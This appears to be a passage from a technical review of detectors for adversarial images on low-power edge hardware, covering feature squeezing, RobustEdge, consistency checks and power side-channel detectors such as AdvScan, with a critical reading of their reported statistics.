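Here y is 1 for an ordinary picture and 0 for an attacked one. The low target is 0.1 in every layer, and the high targets are 0.9, 1.3 and 2. Training starts with the first layer, freezes its weights and moves on to the next. Each layer therefore learns to separate the two kinds of picture by itself, and the device can often stop before the last layer.

To set the thresholds, Moitra and colleagues ran 1,000 ordinary training pictures through the finished detector. At each of the first two layers, the detector passes a picture if its E is below the 62nd percentile of the values for those training pictures, flags it if E is above the 97th, and sends anything in between to the next layer. The last layer has a single threshold at the 92nd percentile.

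These percentiles largely determine the false-positive rate, which is about 5 percent if the three layers' values are independent and 8 percent if every layer ranks the pictures in the same order. The reported accuracy is consistent with this estimate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the classifier labeled 62 percent of ordinary pictures correctly without the detector. With the detector, 59 percent passed and were labeled correctly, so the detector withheld about one in twenty of the pictures that the classifier would have got right.

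### Which attacks the small detector recognises

RobustEdge needs adversarial images for training, and all of them came from PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.98 for that attack, 0.97 for FGSM, and 0.80 for both C&W and AutoAttack. On TinyImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, its AUC for C&W and AutoAttack fell to about 0.70.

Moitra and colleagues summarise the results as AUCs above 0.9 for gradient-based attacks and above 0.7 for score-based attacks, which use the classifier's loss without its gradient. Resemblance to PGD explains the results better than this division, because C&W and part of AutoAttack are also gradient-based. FGSM and most of the other attacks with high AUCs spread a change of limited size over nearly the whole picture, as PGD does, whereas C&W searches for the smallest total change that works. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD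 that adjusts its settings automatically, does not fit this explanation, because its AUC on TinyImageNet is only 0.67 to 0.74.

The detector also had an AUC of 0.97 on plain Gaussian noise, which involves no attack algorithm. It may have learned to recognise noise-like texture, in which case a grainy picture taken in poor light could trigger it too. So RobustEdge detects some unknown attacks, but mainly ones similar to the attack it was trained on.

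The figures for C&W also conflict. On TinyImageNet, 10 percent of the C&W images reportedly escaped the detector and fooled the classifier. If the detector used one score throughout, that result and a false-positive rate of about 6 percent would imply an AUC of at least 0.79, but the reported AUC is 0.70. The F1 score of 0.63 suggests that the detector caught only about half of these images.

The detector does not depend much on which classifier is under attack. When Moitra and colleagues generated the test attacks on a different network from the one used in training, the AUC for FGSM and standard PGD stayed at 0.97 or 0.98. A detector trained on TinyImageNet also worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after they reset its thresholds with 200 ordinary pictures, but one trained on CIFAR-100 worked poorly on TinyImageNet. They did not test an attacker who tries to keep E low while fooling the classifier.

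They also did not test stickers, or adversarial patches, which leave most of the picture unchanged. *EdgeShield* (2024) detects these patches with the first two convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older image network. A patch strongly raises the values in its own area of these layers, and deeper layers spread the effect out. The two layers have fewer than 40,000 weights, but at VGG-16's usual input size each one outputs 3.2 million values. Even at one byte per value, one layer's output takes up ten times the working memory of the STM32F746.

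### What RobustEdge saves

On a simulated 45-nanometre accelerator, RobustEdge used 25 times less energy for detection than one earlier detector attached to a large classifier, and 64 times less than another. The first of those earlier detectors was slightly more accurate than RobustEdge, with an AUC of 0.998 against 0.98 for PGD attacks at 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

Moitra and colleagues also measured the detector on a real Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer. The first layer ran in 0.3 milliseconds and all three in 1.3 milliseconds. Based on the reported current and voltage, the full detector uses about 1.9 millijoules per picture, while sending a picture uses 6.7 millijoules. Stopping early cut the detection energy by 66 percent, to about 0.6 millijoules. The detector therefore saves energy overall only if it withholds at least about one picture in ten, and half of the pictures in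 the test were attacks.

### Comparing the answers for two versions of a picture

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, need no second model. They run the classifier on the original picture and on a simplified copy. An attack often depends on precise pixel values, so simplifying the picture may undo it, while a simplified picture of a cup still looks like a cup. The suspicion score is the total difference between the two sets of class probabilities:

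s = Σ_c |p_c(original) − p_c(simplified)|

Suppose the three-class camera classifies a picture with a sticker in it and outputs probabilities of 0.70 for a pen, 0.20 for a cup and 0.10 for a blank page. Smoothing the picture changes the probabilities to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The score is 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 1.20, out of a maximum of 2.

Xu and colleagues used three kinds of simplification. The first stores each colour value with fewer bits. The second, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated altered pixels. The third, non-local smoothing, averages similar patches from different parts of the picture. Since the defender doesn't know which attack will come, the detector makes several simplified copies and uses the highest score.

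They set the threshold with ordinary pictures alone, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5 percent. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector caught 84.5 percent of successful attacks. Six of the eleven attacks in this average were versions of C&W, and the detector caught 98 to 100 percent of their images. It caught 77 percent of the images from DeepFool, 55 percent from iterated FGSM and only 21 percent from plain FGSM. At a false-positive rate of 1.28 percent, the detector caught 62 percent of successful attacks.

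Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM escapes detection because it makes larger changes. Reducing colours to 5 bits leaves 32 levels, about eight ordinary brightness steps apart. Rounding will usually erase a shift of one step but not a shift of eight.

Feature squeezing and RobustEdge thus each detect attacks that the other detects poorly. In Moitra and colleagues' comparison, feature squeezing had an AUC of 0.505 for PGD at 4/255, no better than guessing. A device could run both detectors, but neither team tested the combination, which could wrongly flag about one ordinary picture in ten at these settings.

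Feature squeezing also depends on attack examples more than its threshold suggests, because Xu and colleagues chose the combination of simplifications that worked best against their test attacks. They also tried an attack that lowers the detection score while fooling the classifier. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 68 percent of the time when it could change pixels without limit, though this often left the digits unrecognisable, and 1 percent of the time when the change was limited to 0.3. Randomly varying the cut-off between black and white reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68 to 17 percent, but attacking three cut-offs at once raised it to 46.5 percent.

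### Making the extra runs cheaper

Every simplified copy normally needs a full run of the classifier. *GERALT* (Chen and Ray, 2023) reduced this computation in two steps. First, it compared answers from a much smaller network, SqueezeNet, instead of the main classifier, AlexNet. Then it passed SqueezeNet's intermediate results to AlexNet's last layers, so the chip could skip AlexNet's early layers.

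The two networks' layers have different dimensions, so connecting them requires matching the size of the data. When Chen and Ray resized the data, the best classification accuracy on a set of traffic signs was 76.6 percent. When they instead changed SqueezeNet's structure to produce data of the right size, accuracy reached 94.7 percent, slightly above the original AlexNet's 93.6 percent.

The design runs on an FPGA board, with a reported speed-up of more than three times over standard accelerators such as Eyeriss. Its circuits run three copies of the small network on different versions of the picture while a fourth unit finishes the classification, and a shared buffer carries data between them. The board has about 9.5 MB of on-chip memory, nearly 70 times as much as the small iCE40 FPGA.

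GERALT detected 94.8 percent of attacks, half a percentage point more than ordinary feature squeezing, but Chen and Ray tested only DeepFool and gave no false-positive rate. The speed-up does not reduce feature squeezing's weakness against FGSM and PGD.

### Newer ways to measure disagreement

More recent detectors also compare altered copies of the picture but measure disagreement differently. BEYOND, which *GraphRectify* (2026) describes, compares the picture and its copies using features from a network trained without labels. C-EDL comes from GuardAI, a European Union project on edge AI security. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) explain the method in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*.

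C-EDL requires a classifier that outputs an amount of evidence α for each class instead of probabilities. With K classes and total evidence S, the uncertainty is K/S. If the evidence for a cup, a pen and a blank page is 28, 1 and 1, the uncertainty is 3/30, or 0.1. C-EDL runs the classifier on several transformed copies of the input and measures how much the evidence for each class varies between copies and how strongly classes compete within each copy. The more conflict it finds, the more it shrinks all the evidence. Halving the three values would double the uncertainty to 0.2 without changing the predicted class.

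On handwritten digits under the strongest PGD attack tested, a classifier with C-EDL accepted fewer than 20 percent of the attacked pictures, while the same type of classifier without it accepted more than 60 percent. GUIDE, another GuardAI method, trains a small add-on model on increasingly corrupted pictures instead of attacked ones. Its AUC was typically above 0.9 for PGD, FGSM and random black and white dots. GUIDE reads the classifier's internal layers, so it would not work if the classifier were a sealed program. Handwritten digits are an easy test. Feature squeezing caught 98 percent of attacks on them but 84.5 percent on CIFAR-10.

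*AEGIS* (2026) criticises most detectors that use transformed copies of the input for ignoring the meaning of the scene. A sticker's large, coherent pattern, for example, can survive smoothing and fool the classifier in both the original and the smoothed copy.

### Checking one view of a scene against another

Cars and drones often run several networks on the same picture. An object detector draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to each one. In the GuardAI design, the system checks whether the most common segmentation label inside each box matches the object detector's label. The share of matching boxes is the consistency score. Pikoulis and colleagues report that attacks often lower this score considerably, but they give no detection rates.

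*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) tests a similar check on road scenes. Two detections match if they have the same label and their areas overlap enough, for example by 50 percent of their combined area. If the object detector finds ten objects, the segmentation network finds eight, and four pairs match, then the matching shares are 0.4 and 0.5. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of these shares, about 0.44.

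Across 30 pairs of networks, the AUC always exceeded 0.85 and reached 0.999 for the best pairs, which had similar designs. The attack fooled both networks in these pairs but made them report different false objects, so their answers disagreed more than if it had fooled only one.

The PGD attacks in this test had a budget of 16/255, and detection was weaker at smaller budgets. Chen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to make the two networks agree. It raised the average consistency score from about 0.1 to 0.52, compared with 0.91 for ordinary pictures, but the AUC was still 0.95. The attack optimized the similarity between the networks' preliminary detections, not the consistency score itself, so an attack that targets the score directly might evade detection more often.

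An average over the whole picture could also miss an attack on a single object. Suppose both networks correctly find 20 objects, and an attack then hides one of them from the object detector. The matching shares become 19/19 and 19/20, giving a score of 0.97, higher than the average for ordinary pictures. The check did work in a small road test with a printed stop sign. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still recognised it, and the system logged an alert.

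GuardAI also combines ordinary and infrared cameras, but as a fallback rather than a detector. When Pikoulis and colleagues added noise to drone images, the mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, was 20.3 for the ordinary camera, 27.5 for infrared and 28.4 for both together. The combination found slightly more objects than infrared alone, but a larger share of its detections were false. A patch optimised against both cameras still suppressed detection. The system treats every picture as attacked, because it does not yet have a detector to trigger the fallback.

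A third GuardAI check reduces a picture to a 64-bit fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, and counts the bits that differ from a reference picture's hash. This could reveal tampering between the camera and the network, but not a sticker already in the scene, because the camera has no clean reference. Small perturbations may also leave the hash unchanged, since it is designed to ignore minor differences.

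### Memory, extra runs and attack data

| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation | Use of attack examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustEdge | 12 KB of weights, plus layer outputs | one to three small layers | training |
| Feature squeezing | room for a copy of the picture | one full run per copy | choosing the simplifications |
| GERALT | SqueezeNet and data buffers | three small runs, less AlexNet's early layers | not needed for the threshold |
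| C-EDL | room for copies and their evidence | one full run per copy | none in the design |
| Boxes against segmentation | 350 MB for both networks in Chen and colleagues' test | one run of the second network | choosing the best pair |

RobustEdge can need much more memory than the 12 KB. If its layers keep the full resolution of the three-class camera's pictures, the outputs of the first two take another 192 KB at 16 bits. Feature squeezing needs less memory because its runs can use the same memory one after another, but it takes more time. At 159 milliseconds per run, the original and three copies would take about 0.64 seconds, not counting the time to simplify the copies. Median smoothing alone would halve that time, and on CIFAR-10 it caught 83.6 percent of successful attacks, almost as many as the three methods combined.

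The consistency check needs 350 MB, far more than any microcontroller has, and Chen and colleagues ran it at only 20 pictures a second. But a car that already runs both networks only has to compare their outputs, which adds very little computation.

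## Detection from power draw and hardware counters

The buyer of a sealed network can still measure the current the chip draws while computing the activations. Engineers call such a physical or low-level trace of a computation a side channel. Attackers use side channels to steal cryptographic keys, and several research groups now use them to look for adversarial inputs. This method doesn't require running the network a second time, but it usually requires extra hardware.

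### Why activations affect the power draw

Most of the variation in a digital chip's current comes from switching. A wire that changes between 0 and 1 charges or discharges a small capacitance, while a wire that keeps its value uses very little. A formula in *NNReArch* (2022), a defence against the theft of network designs through electromagnetic emissions, expresses the current at time t as

I(t) = C · V · f · D(t) / 2

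Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and D(t) the amount of switching. On a chip with a fixed clock frequency and voltage, only D(t) changes from one input to the next.

The amount of switching depends on bit patterns. A memory cell that goes from 7 (00000111) to 8 (00001000) flips four bits, and one that goes from 8 to 9 flips only one. A network runs much the same instructions for every picture, but the activations differ, so different bits flip. The activations in the last layer determine the answer, so a successful attack has to change them, which also changes the switching there.

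Extra current also lowers the voltage across the whole chip for a moment, because the supply wiring has a resistance R and an inductance L:

V_drop = I·R + L·(dI/dt)

A detector can measure either the current or the drop in voltage. Attacks are hard to detect this way because any two ordinary pictures also cause different transistor switching, and the chip's other activity adds noise.

### AdvScan, step by step

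Paul and Zuzak put a 10-ohm shunt resistor in the supply line of a microcontroller. When the current changes by one milliampere, the voltage across the shunt changes by 10 millivolts. An analogue-to-digital converter records this voltage as a series of numbers called the power trace.

AdvScan uses only the part of the trace from the network's last layer. Paul and Zuzak chose this layer because it gave the clearest signal when they tested every layer of two networks with an attacked input.

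A single raw trace is too noisy to distinguish an attacked picture from an ordinary one. Paul and Zuzak saw a clear difference only after averaging 150 traces of each kind, and a detector cannot rely on averaging because an attacker may submit a picture only once. They therefore added a band-pass filter that keeps only frequencies within 10 kilohertz of 26.25 megahertz, where all their traces had a peak. They attribute this peak to the chip's regular operation.

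Before deployment, the defender records about 100 ordinary inputs for each class and filters their traces. One of these traces, chosen at random, becomes the template for its class. The defender then computes the Pearson correlation between the template a and every other trace b in the class:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

The correlation is 1 if the two traces have exactly the same shape, even if one is larger than the other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The mean and standard deviation of the resulting values describe how much ordinary inputs vary.

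At runtime, AdvScan records one trace, filters it and correlates it with the template for the class the network predicted. If a sticker makes the three-class camera classify a cup as a pen, AdvScan uses the pen template. A t-test converts the correlation into a p-value, which is the chance that an ordinary input would deviate at least this much. AdvScan flags the input if the p-value is below 10⁻⁵. The device can hold back its answer until the test is done, or answer at once and raise an alarm afterwards.

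### What AdvScan detected

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers, the STM32F303RC and the STM32L562RE. Each ran three networks: a small handwritten-digit classifier, a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and a network that recognises spoken commands. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, and C&W under three norms. Across 318,400 test inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks, 24 of them on spoken commands, and flagged no ordinary inputs.

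These results are far better than those of the detectors that read activations directly. TERMon, for example, flagged only 16.1 percent of successful PGD images. A power trace cannot contain more information about an image than the computation that produced the trace, but TERMon reduces that computation to eight numbers, which may explain part of the gap. The two teams also used different networks and attack budgets.

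Paul and Zuzak do not say how many inputs were attacked and how many were ordinary. According to their abstract, AdvScan detected 99.984 percent of attacks. If the 40 misses are the other 0.016 percent, the test contained about 250,000 attacked inputs and 68,000 ordinary ones. But 99.984 percent is also AdvScan's overall accuracy on the first microcontroller, so the abstract may mistakenly give that accuracy as the detection rate. With 68,000 ordinary inputs and no false positives, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 23,000. At that rate, the three-class camera would raise about one false flag an hour.

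The network's own mistakes should also cause false positives. If the CIFAR-10 network classifies an unaltered picture of a cat as a dog, AdvScan compares the trace with the dog template, just as it would after an attack. Paul and Zuzak give no separate results for such pictures. They may have tested only pictures that the network classified correctly, or AdvScan may respond to something other than the mismatch between picture and class.

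One experiment tested whether abnormal activations coincide with abnormal power draw, using attacks that made the network classify a handwritten 0 as a 6. The attacked digits scored much higher than ordinary zeros on both measures. However, the activation score was the distance from the average ordinary 0, and an ordinary 6 would also be far from that average. The experiment shows that the attacks change activations and power draw, but not that the attacked digits' activations differ from those of genuine sixes.

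### Speed and the recording equipment

Detection on the chip takes about 2.6 milliseconds in total, with roughly 1 millisecond to record 5,000 samples while the network runs and 1.65 milliseconds to analyse them. A second microcontroller could do the analysis instead, but Paul and Zuzak estimate that transferring the 10 KB trace would bring the total to 12.6 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 milliseconds over a slow one.

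The 2.6 milliseconds include an inference time of 0.96 milliseconds, which cannot apply to all three networks. A 20-layer ResNet has about 270,000 weights. Ellis's camera, which has a faster processor, takes 159 milliseconds to run a network less than a tenth of that size.

Another problem is that the filter, as described, works only with the external converter that Paul and Zuzak also used, which takes 105 million samples a second. A converter can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. The converters built into the two microcontrollers take 5.14 and 5.33 million samples a second, so their limit is about 2.6 megahertz, a tenth of the filter's 26.25 megahertz. A signal at the filter's frequency would show up in their recordings at a false frequency of about half a megahertz, if it got through the converter's input circuit at all.

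They do not report detection results separately for the two kinds of converter. If the external converter produced those results, the 40 misses and the 2.6 milliseconds describe different set-ups. The two converters' recordings also cover different amounts of the inference. At the external converter's speed, 5,000 samples last 0.048 milliseconds, which is short enough to isolate one layer. At the built-in converter's speed, they last 0.97 milliseconds, as long as the whole inference.

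Even the external recording contains little detail after filtering. A 20-kilohertz band observed for 0.048 milliseconds can hold only about two independent numbers, roughly the strength and timing of a single wave. The correlation does not depend on strength, so AdvScan would rely mainly on small shifts in timing.

Timing in turn depends on knowing exactly when the last layer starts. In the experiments, trigger signals marked its beginning and end. A sealed program may not provide these signals, so Paul and Zuzak suggest finding the layer by its recurring pattern in a longer trace. Their results do not show how well AdvScan would work with this method.

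The 10-ohm shunt would not suit every board either. Ellis's camera draws about 0.45 watts, or 136 milliamperes at 3.3 volts. The shunt would take 1.4 of the 3.3 volts, and the camera would probably shut down. A one-ohm shunt would take only 0.14 volts, but the signal would be ten times weaker.

### The printed t-test does not fit the results

The formula in Paul and Zuzak's paper is that of a standard one-sample t-test, which determines whether the mean of a sample differs from a given value:

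t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s/√n)

The most natural way to apply the formula here is to let x̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation of n = 100 ordinary correlations, and μ₀ the correlation of the new input. The formula includes √n because an average of 100 values varies a tenth as much as a single value. But AdvScan tests a single new value, and single values often fall well away from the average.

The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose an ordinary input has a correlation half a standard deviation from the mean. Then |t| = 0.5 × √100 = 5. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a |t| of about 4.65, so AdvScan would flag this input. It would flag every input more than 0.465 standard deviations from the mean. If the correlations are normally distributed, about 64 percent of ordinary inputs would be false positives. Paul and Zuzak report none.

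A test for a single new value r uses a different denominator:

t = (r − x̄) / (s·√(1 + 1/n))

The same ordinary input now has a |t| of 0.498 and passes easily. AdvScan would flag only inputs at least about 4.7 standard deviations from the mean, including one ordinary input in 100,000. Even if all 318,400 test inputs had been ordinary, it would have flagged only about three on average, so finding no false positives would not be surprising.

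Paul and Zuzak may well have used something close to this second test. Elsewhere they write "n = 1" for the single measurement at runtime. If they also used n = 1 in the formula, with s taken from the ordinary correlations, the result would differ from the correct one by only half a percent. The paper links to no code that would show which test they used. It also swaps the conditions for its two hypotheses, so the formula may be another error in the write-up.

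Under the printed test with n = 100, an attack has to shift the correlation by only about half a standard deviation to be caught. Under the test for a single value, near-complete detection requires nearly every attack to shift it by more than 4.7 standard deviations. Paul and Zuzak describe the gap between their filtered example traces as small and the separation as "not perfect". Only the printed test can explain how such a small gap leads to near-complete detection, and only the single-value test can explain the absence of false positives.

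The threshold of 10⁻⁵ also assumes that ordinary correlations follow a normal distribution far from the mean. Paul and Zuzak checked 100 values per class with the Shapiro–Wilk test and found no significant departure from normality, but 100 values are too few to estimate how often one-in-100,000 events occur. Subsets of fewer than about 60 values appeared non-normal, which is odd because the test is usually less likely to detect departures from normality in small samples.

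### Attackers who know about AdvScan

Paul and Zuzak also simulated an attacker who knows how AdvScan works and can see its p-values. The attacker starts with a strong attack and reduces its strength until AdvScan stops flagging the input, then checks whether the network still gives the wrong answer. In 500 trials per attack, the network never gave the wrong answer once AdvScan had stopped flagging the input.

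This attacker only weakens attacks that were designed without regard to the detector. It also lowers the strength in large steps, such as from 0.05 to 0.01, so it could skip a strength that would have worked. A stronger attacker would also choose the direction of the change so that it both produces the wrong answer and matches the template for that wrong class.

Such an attacker might not need to measure power. The switching in the last layer depends on its fixed weights and on the activations that enter it. An attacker with a copy of the network, such as one working with the vendor, could alter a picture of a cup until those activations match the ones from a genuine picture of a pen. The last layer would then do almost the same computation for both pictures and draw almost the same power. Gan and colleagues' adaptive attack on Ptolemy worked in a similar way.

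### Other detectors fitted on ordinary inputs

AdvScan needs only ordinary inputs to set its templates and threshold. *Towards Functional Safety of Neural Network Hardware Accelerators* (Meyers, Hefenbrock and colleagues in Karlsruhe, 2025) takes the same approach to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs on FPGAs, with voltage sensors on the FPGA next to the network. Signals travel more slowly through a chip's wiring when the voltage drops, and each sensor records the delay as a row of ones and zeros. The detector counts the ones, averages the counts across the sensors and reduces the resulting trace to a score, such as its minimum or sum.

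The detectors for the handwritten-digit and traffic-sign networks needed one threshold each. The CIFAR-10 detector needed nine, for different parts of the trace, and reached a decision roughly three quarters of the way through the inference. All three networks used one-bit weights and activations, which cause less switching than larger numbers and leave the detector a weaker signal.

The table shows the share of OOD inputs that the detector flagged when it also flagged 5 percent of ordinary inputs. The last column gives the best result among four scores based on the network's outputs, including confidence and entropy, computed in the fixed-point arithmetic common on such chips.

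| Network trained on | OOD inputs | Voltage sensors | Best output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | 69% | 37% |
| Handwritten digits | Corrupted digits | 33% | 11% |
| Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 in grey | 87% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 50% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 32% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 22% | 50% |
| Traffic signs | TinyImageNet | 87% | 46% |
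| Traffic signs | House numbers | 41% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 62% | 56% |

The sensors also detected nearly all random noise. They did better than the output scores in most cases but worse in two of the three CIFAR-10 cases, where Meyers and colleagues suspect that the network's lower accuracy made its ordinary power profile less distinct. The corrupted digits were hard to detect because they most closely resemble ordinary ones. Meyers and colleagues tested no adversarial attacks, which can produce pictures even closer to ordinary ones.

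The decision circuit uses 60 lookup tables, compared with 3,733 for TERMon, but the sensors use another 2,136. The sensors and circuit together draw 0.289 watts, which adds 31 percent to the power drawn by the network's own circuits. The sensors, which run at four times the network's clock frequency, draw most of the added power.

The accelerator does not clear its internal values between pictures, so the switching depends on the previous picture as well as the current one. Meyers and colleagues therefore calibrated on transitions between ordinary pictures and tested on transitions from an ordinary picture to an OOD one. When a camera points at a still scene, successive pictures are nearly identical, so few bits flip, and a threshold calibrated on unrelated photographs may not suit such a scene. If a sticker stays in view, only the first picture with the sticker follows an ordinary one.

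The sensors also create a privacy risk. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, reconstructed private images and sounds from the voltage inside such chips. A device that saves power traces for later analysis may be saving data from which its owner's pictures can be reconstructed. Meyers also trained networks to leak less, which cut the success of a side-channel attack by about 43 percent with little loss of accuracy. Such training would probably weaken a power-based detector too, because the detector and the attack rely on the same signal.

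Many processors have hardware performance counters, a digital alternative to voltage sensors. They count events such as failed attempts to find data in fast memory. *AdvHunter* (2024) uses these counters to detect adversarial examples and needs only the predicted class from the network. In their comparison of detectors, Paul and Zuzak list AdvHunter's accuracy as 98.74 percent and report that it needs no attack examples. However, simple microcontrollers have few or no such counters.

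*EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) uses the chip's electromagnetic emissions to detect attacks. In a comparison by Yan, Qiu and Zhang, it detects 94 percent of adversarial examples with a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Paul and Zuzak give its detection time as 169 milliseconds. In their text, they describe a classifier that learns to tell ordinary from attacked inputs, but in their table they list it as needing no attack data.

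### Detectors that learn from attacks

*A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) presents UniGuard, a detector for FPGAs that learns from examples of attacks. UniGuard measures voltage through signal delays and passes the resulting trace to a neural network with five recurrent layers, which process it as a sequence. The detector sorts each trace into one of four categories: ordinary use, an adversarial example, a backdoor or an attempt to copy the monitored network. A backdoor is a hidden flaw, planted during training, that a particular pattern in the input activates.

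Yan and colleagues generated 400 random networks for handwritten digits, with 2 to 18 layers, and recorded them under nine attack methods. UniGuard recognised 97.4 percent of ordinary traces but only 68.6 percent of adversarial examples. Some attempts to copy a network use adversarial examples as queries, so Yan and colleagues also counted it as correct when UniGuard mistook one for the other. This raised the figure for adversarial examples to 92.1 percent and overall accuracy to 94.0 percent.

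UniGuard did worse on new attacks. Its accuracy was 62.6 percent on DeepFool and a new way of copying networks, neither of which was in the training data, and 83.1 percent on new backdoors. It wrongly flagged 4.4 percent of ordinary traces in this test.

An adaptive attacker tried to make UniGuard classify attacked inputs as ordinary, using up to 65,536 queries per input to estimate which changes would help. It almost never succeeded, but it could make a further change of at most 1/255 to each attacked input, while the FGSM attack in the training data had a budget of 0.5. Measurement noise also made the estimates unreliable, which is a real obstacle for an attacker who has to work from power traces.

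UniGuard's sensor uses less than 0.5 percent of the FPGA's lookup tables. That figure excludes the recurrent network, which Yan and colleagues ran on a server with a large graphics processor. A small device would have to send every trace to such a server or fit a second neural network on its own hardware.

SAMURAI uses counters built into the accelerator, instead of voltage sensors, to record how the network behaves as it runs. Its detector, trained on DeepFool images, reached an accuracy of up to 97 percent. As with Ptolemy, this is weak evidence of how well it detects unknown attacks.

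*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, looks for flipped bits in the weights instead of attacked inputs. Like TERMon, it uses counters to track each layer's share of zeros, entropy and other statistics. The detector, trained on both intact and damaged networks, was up to 98 percent accurate on image networks. The group estimates that the circuits add less than 4 percent to chip area, less than 3 percent to energy use and about 10 percent to inference time.

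Those overhead figures and the accuracy figures come from different versions of the detector. Rahaman and colleagues measured the accuracy of SAMURAI's successor on a graphics processor, where software imitated the counters and three large classifiers made the decision together. To estimate the overhead, they designed a circuit for a much smaller network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, trained to imitate the large classifiers. Their results therefore don't show how accurate a detector of this size would be on a real chip, even for the damage it was trained to recognise.

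### Temperature, ageing and recalibration

Power draw changes with temperature and as a chip ages, even if the pictures stay the same. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that AdvScan cannot distinguish these changes from attacks, hardware faults or a new version of the network. They recommend recalibrating periodically but report no tests at different temperatures or on aged chips.

A small drift could cause many false positives. Suppose AdvScan uses the test for a single new value and flags one ordinary input in 100,000. If warming moves the average correlation two standard deviations towards the threshold, that rate rises to roughly 1 in 200, and a shift of three raises it to about 1 in 20. A shift in the other direction would make attacks harder to detect.

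Meyers and colleagues chose their type of voltage sensor partly because it is less sensitive to temperature than the alternatives. They also store their thresholds in memory, so a device can update them without changing its circuits. Counting zeros or memory accesses avoids much of the temperature problem, because these counts don't change when the chip warms up.

Accuracy also depends on the sensor's position. When Yan and colleagues moved UniGuard's sensor to other parts of the FPGA, the detector's accuracy fell from 94 percent to between 41 and 48 percent. Adding some traces from the new positions to the training data raised it to between 70 and 91 percent. An engineer who rearranges the circuits on an FPGA might therefore have to retrain the detector.

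To recalibrate AdvScan with 101 pictures per class, the three-class camera would need 303 pictures, which it could process in about 48 seconds. At one byte per colour value, the pictures would take up 3.7 MB, which fits easily on the camera's memory card. Stored pictures are safer for this purpose than live ones, which may include attacks. AdvScan picks each template at random from its calibration traces, so a single attacked picture among 101 would have about a 1 percent chance of becoming the template for its class.

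Calibrating at one temperature may not be enough for a camera that sits in the sun by day and in the cold at night. The camera might need a separate set of templates for each temperature range. A full-length template of 5,000 samples takes up 10 KB, so templates for three classes and four temperature ranges would take up 120 KB. That is more than a third of the STM32F746's working memory, although the templates could stay in its larger permanent storage.

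Retraining the network also requires recalibrating the detector, because the new weights change the switching for every picture and the old templates no longer describe ordinary behaviour. Paul and Zuzak treat each template as specific to one chip and one network, and they do not report whether it would work on a second chip of the same type. If it does not, every camera in a fleet must run its own calibration after each update before its detector can be switched back on.

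## How far detection holds against attacks nobody planned for

TERMon flagged 16.1 percent of successful PGD images, while AdvScan missed almost no attacks of any kind. Both results come from attacks that targeted only the network. A device in the field may meet attacks that no test included, so a defender wants to know how well a detector does against the worst attack within a given budget. Defenders can't measure this directly because they can't try every attack. But *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a theorem that makes claims about worst-case detection easier to judge.

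### Turning a detector into a classifier

A network and its detector can be treated as one system that either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust on an ordinary picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other picture within ε of x. A system that rejects everything is not robust by this definition, because it also rejects x.

Tramèr showed how to turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects a picture and is robust at half the distance. Suppose an attacker has changed x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. The classifier takes two steps:

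1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return that picture's label.

A label from step 1 is right, because x̂ lies within ε of x, where the system accepts no picture with a wrong label. The search in step 2 always has something to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may come across a different accepted picture, x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

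d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ also has the right label. If ε is 16/255, for example, the attacker can shift each colour value by up to eight brightness steps and the search can shift it by up to eight more, for a total of at most sixteen. Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

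The search makes this classifier far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and each has up to 17 options within eight steps of its original value. The search may therefore have to check up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. Gradient methods are faster, but they may fail to find an accepted picture even when one exists.

Conversely, a similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any picture that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2 of it. Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, fit the theorem well. One certified classifier was robust on 39 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures at 4/255, and a certified detector was robust on 37 percent at 8/255.

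### What detection claims imply

The slow classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so Tramèr argues that a claim of robust detection should surprise researchers as much as a claim of robust classification at half the distance. No one has shown how unlimited computing time could make robust classification easy, and the obstacle seems to be a lack of data. Adversarial training can already make a network robust on all of CIFAR-10's training pictures, but the robustness doesn't carry over fully to new ones.

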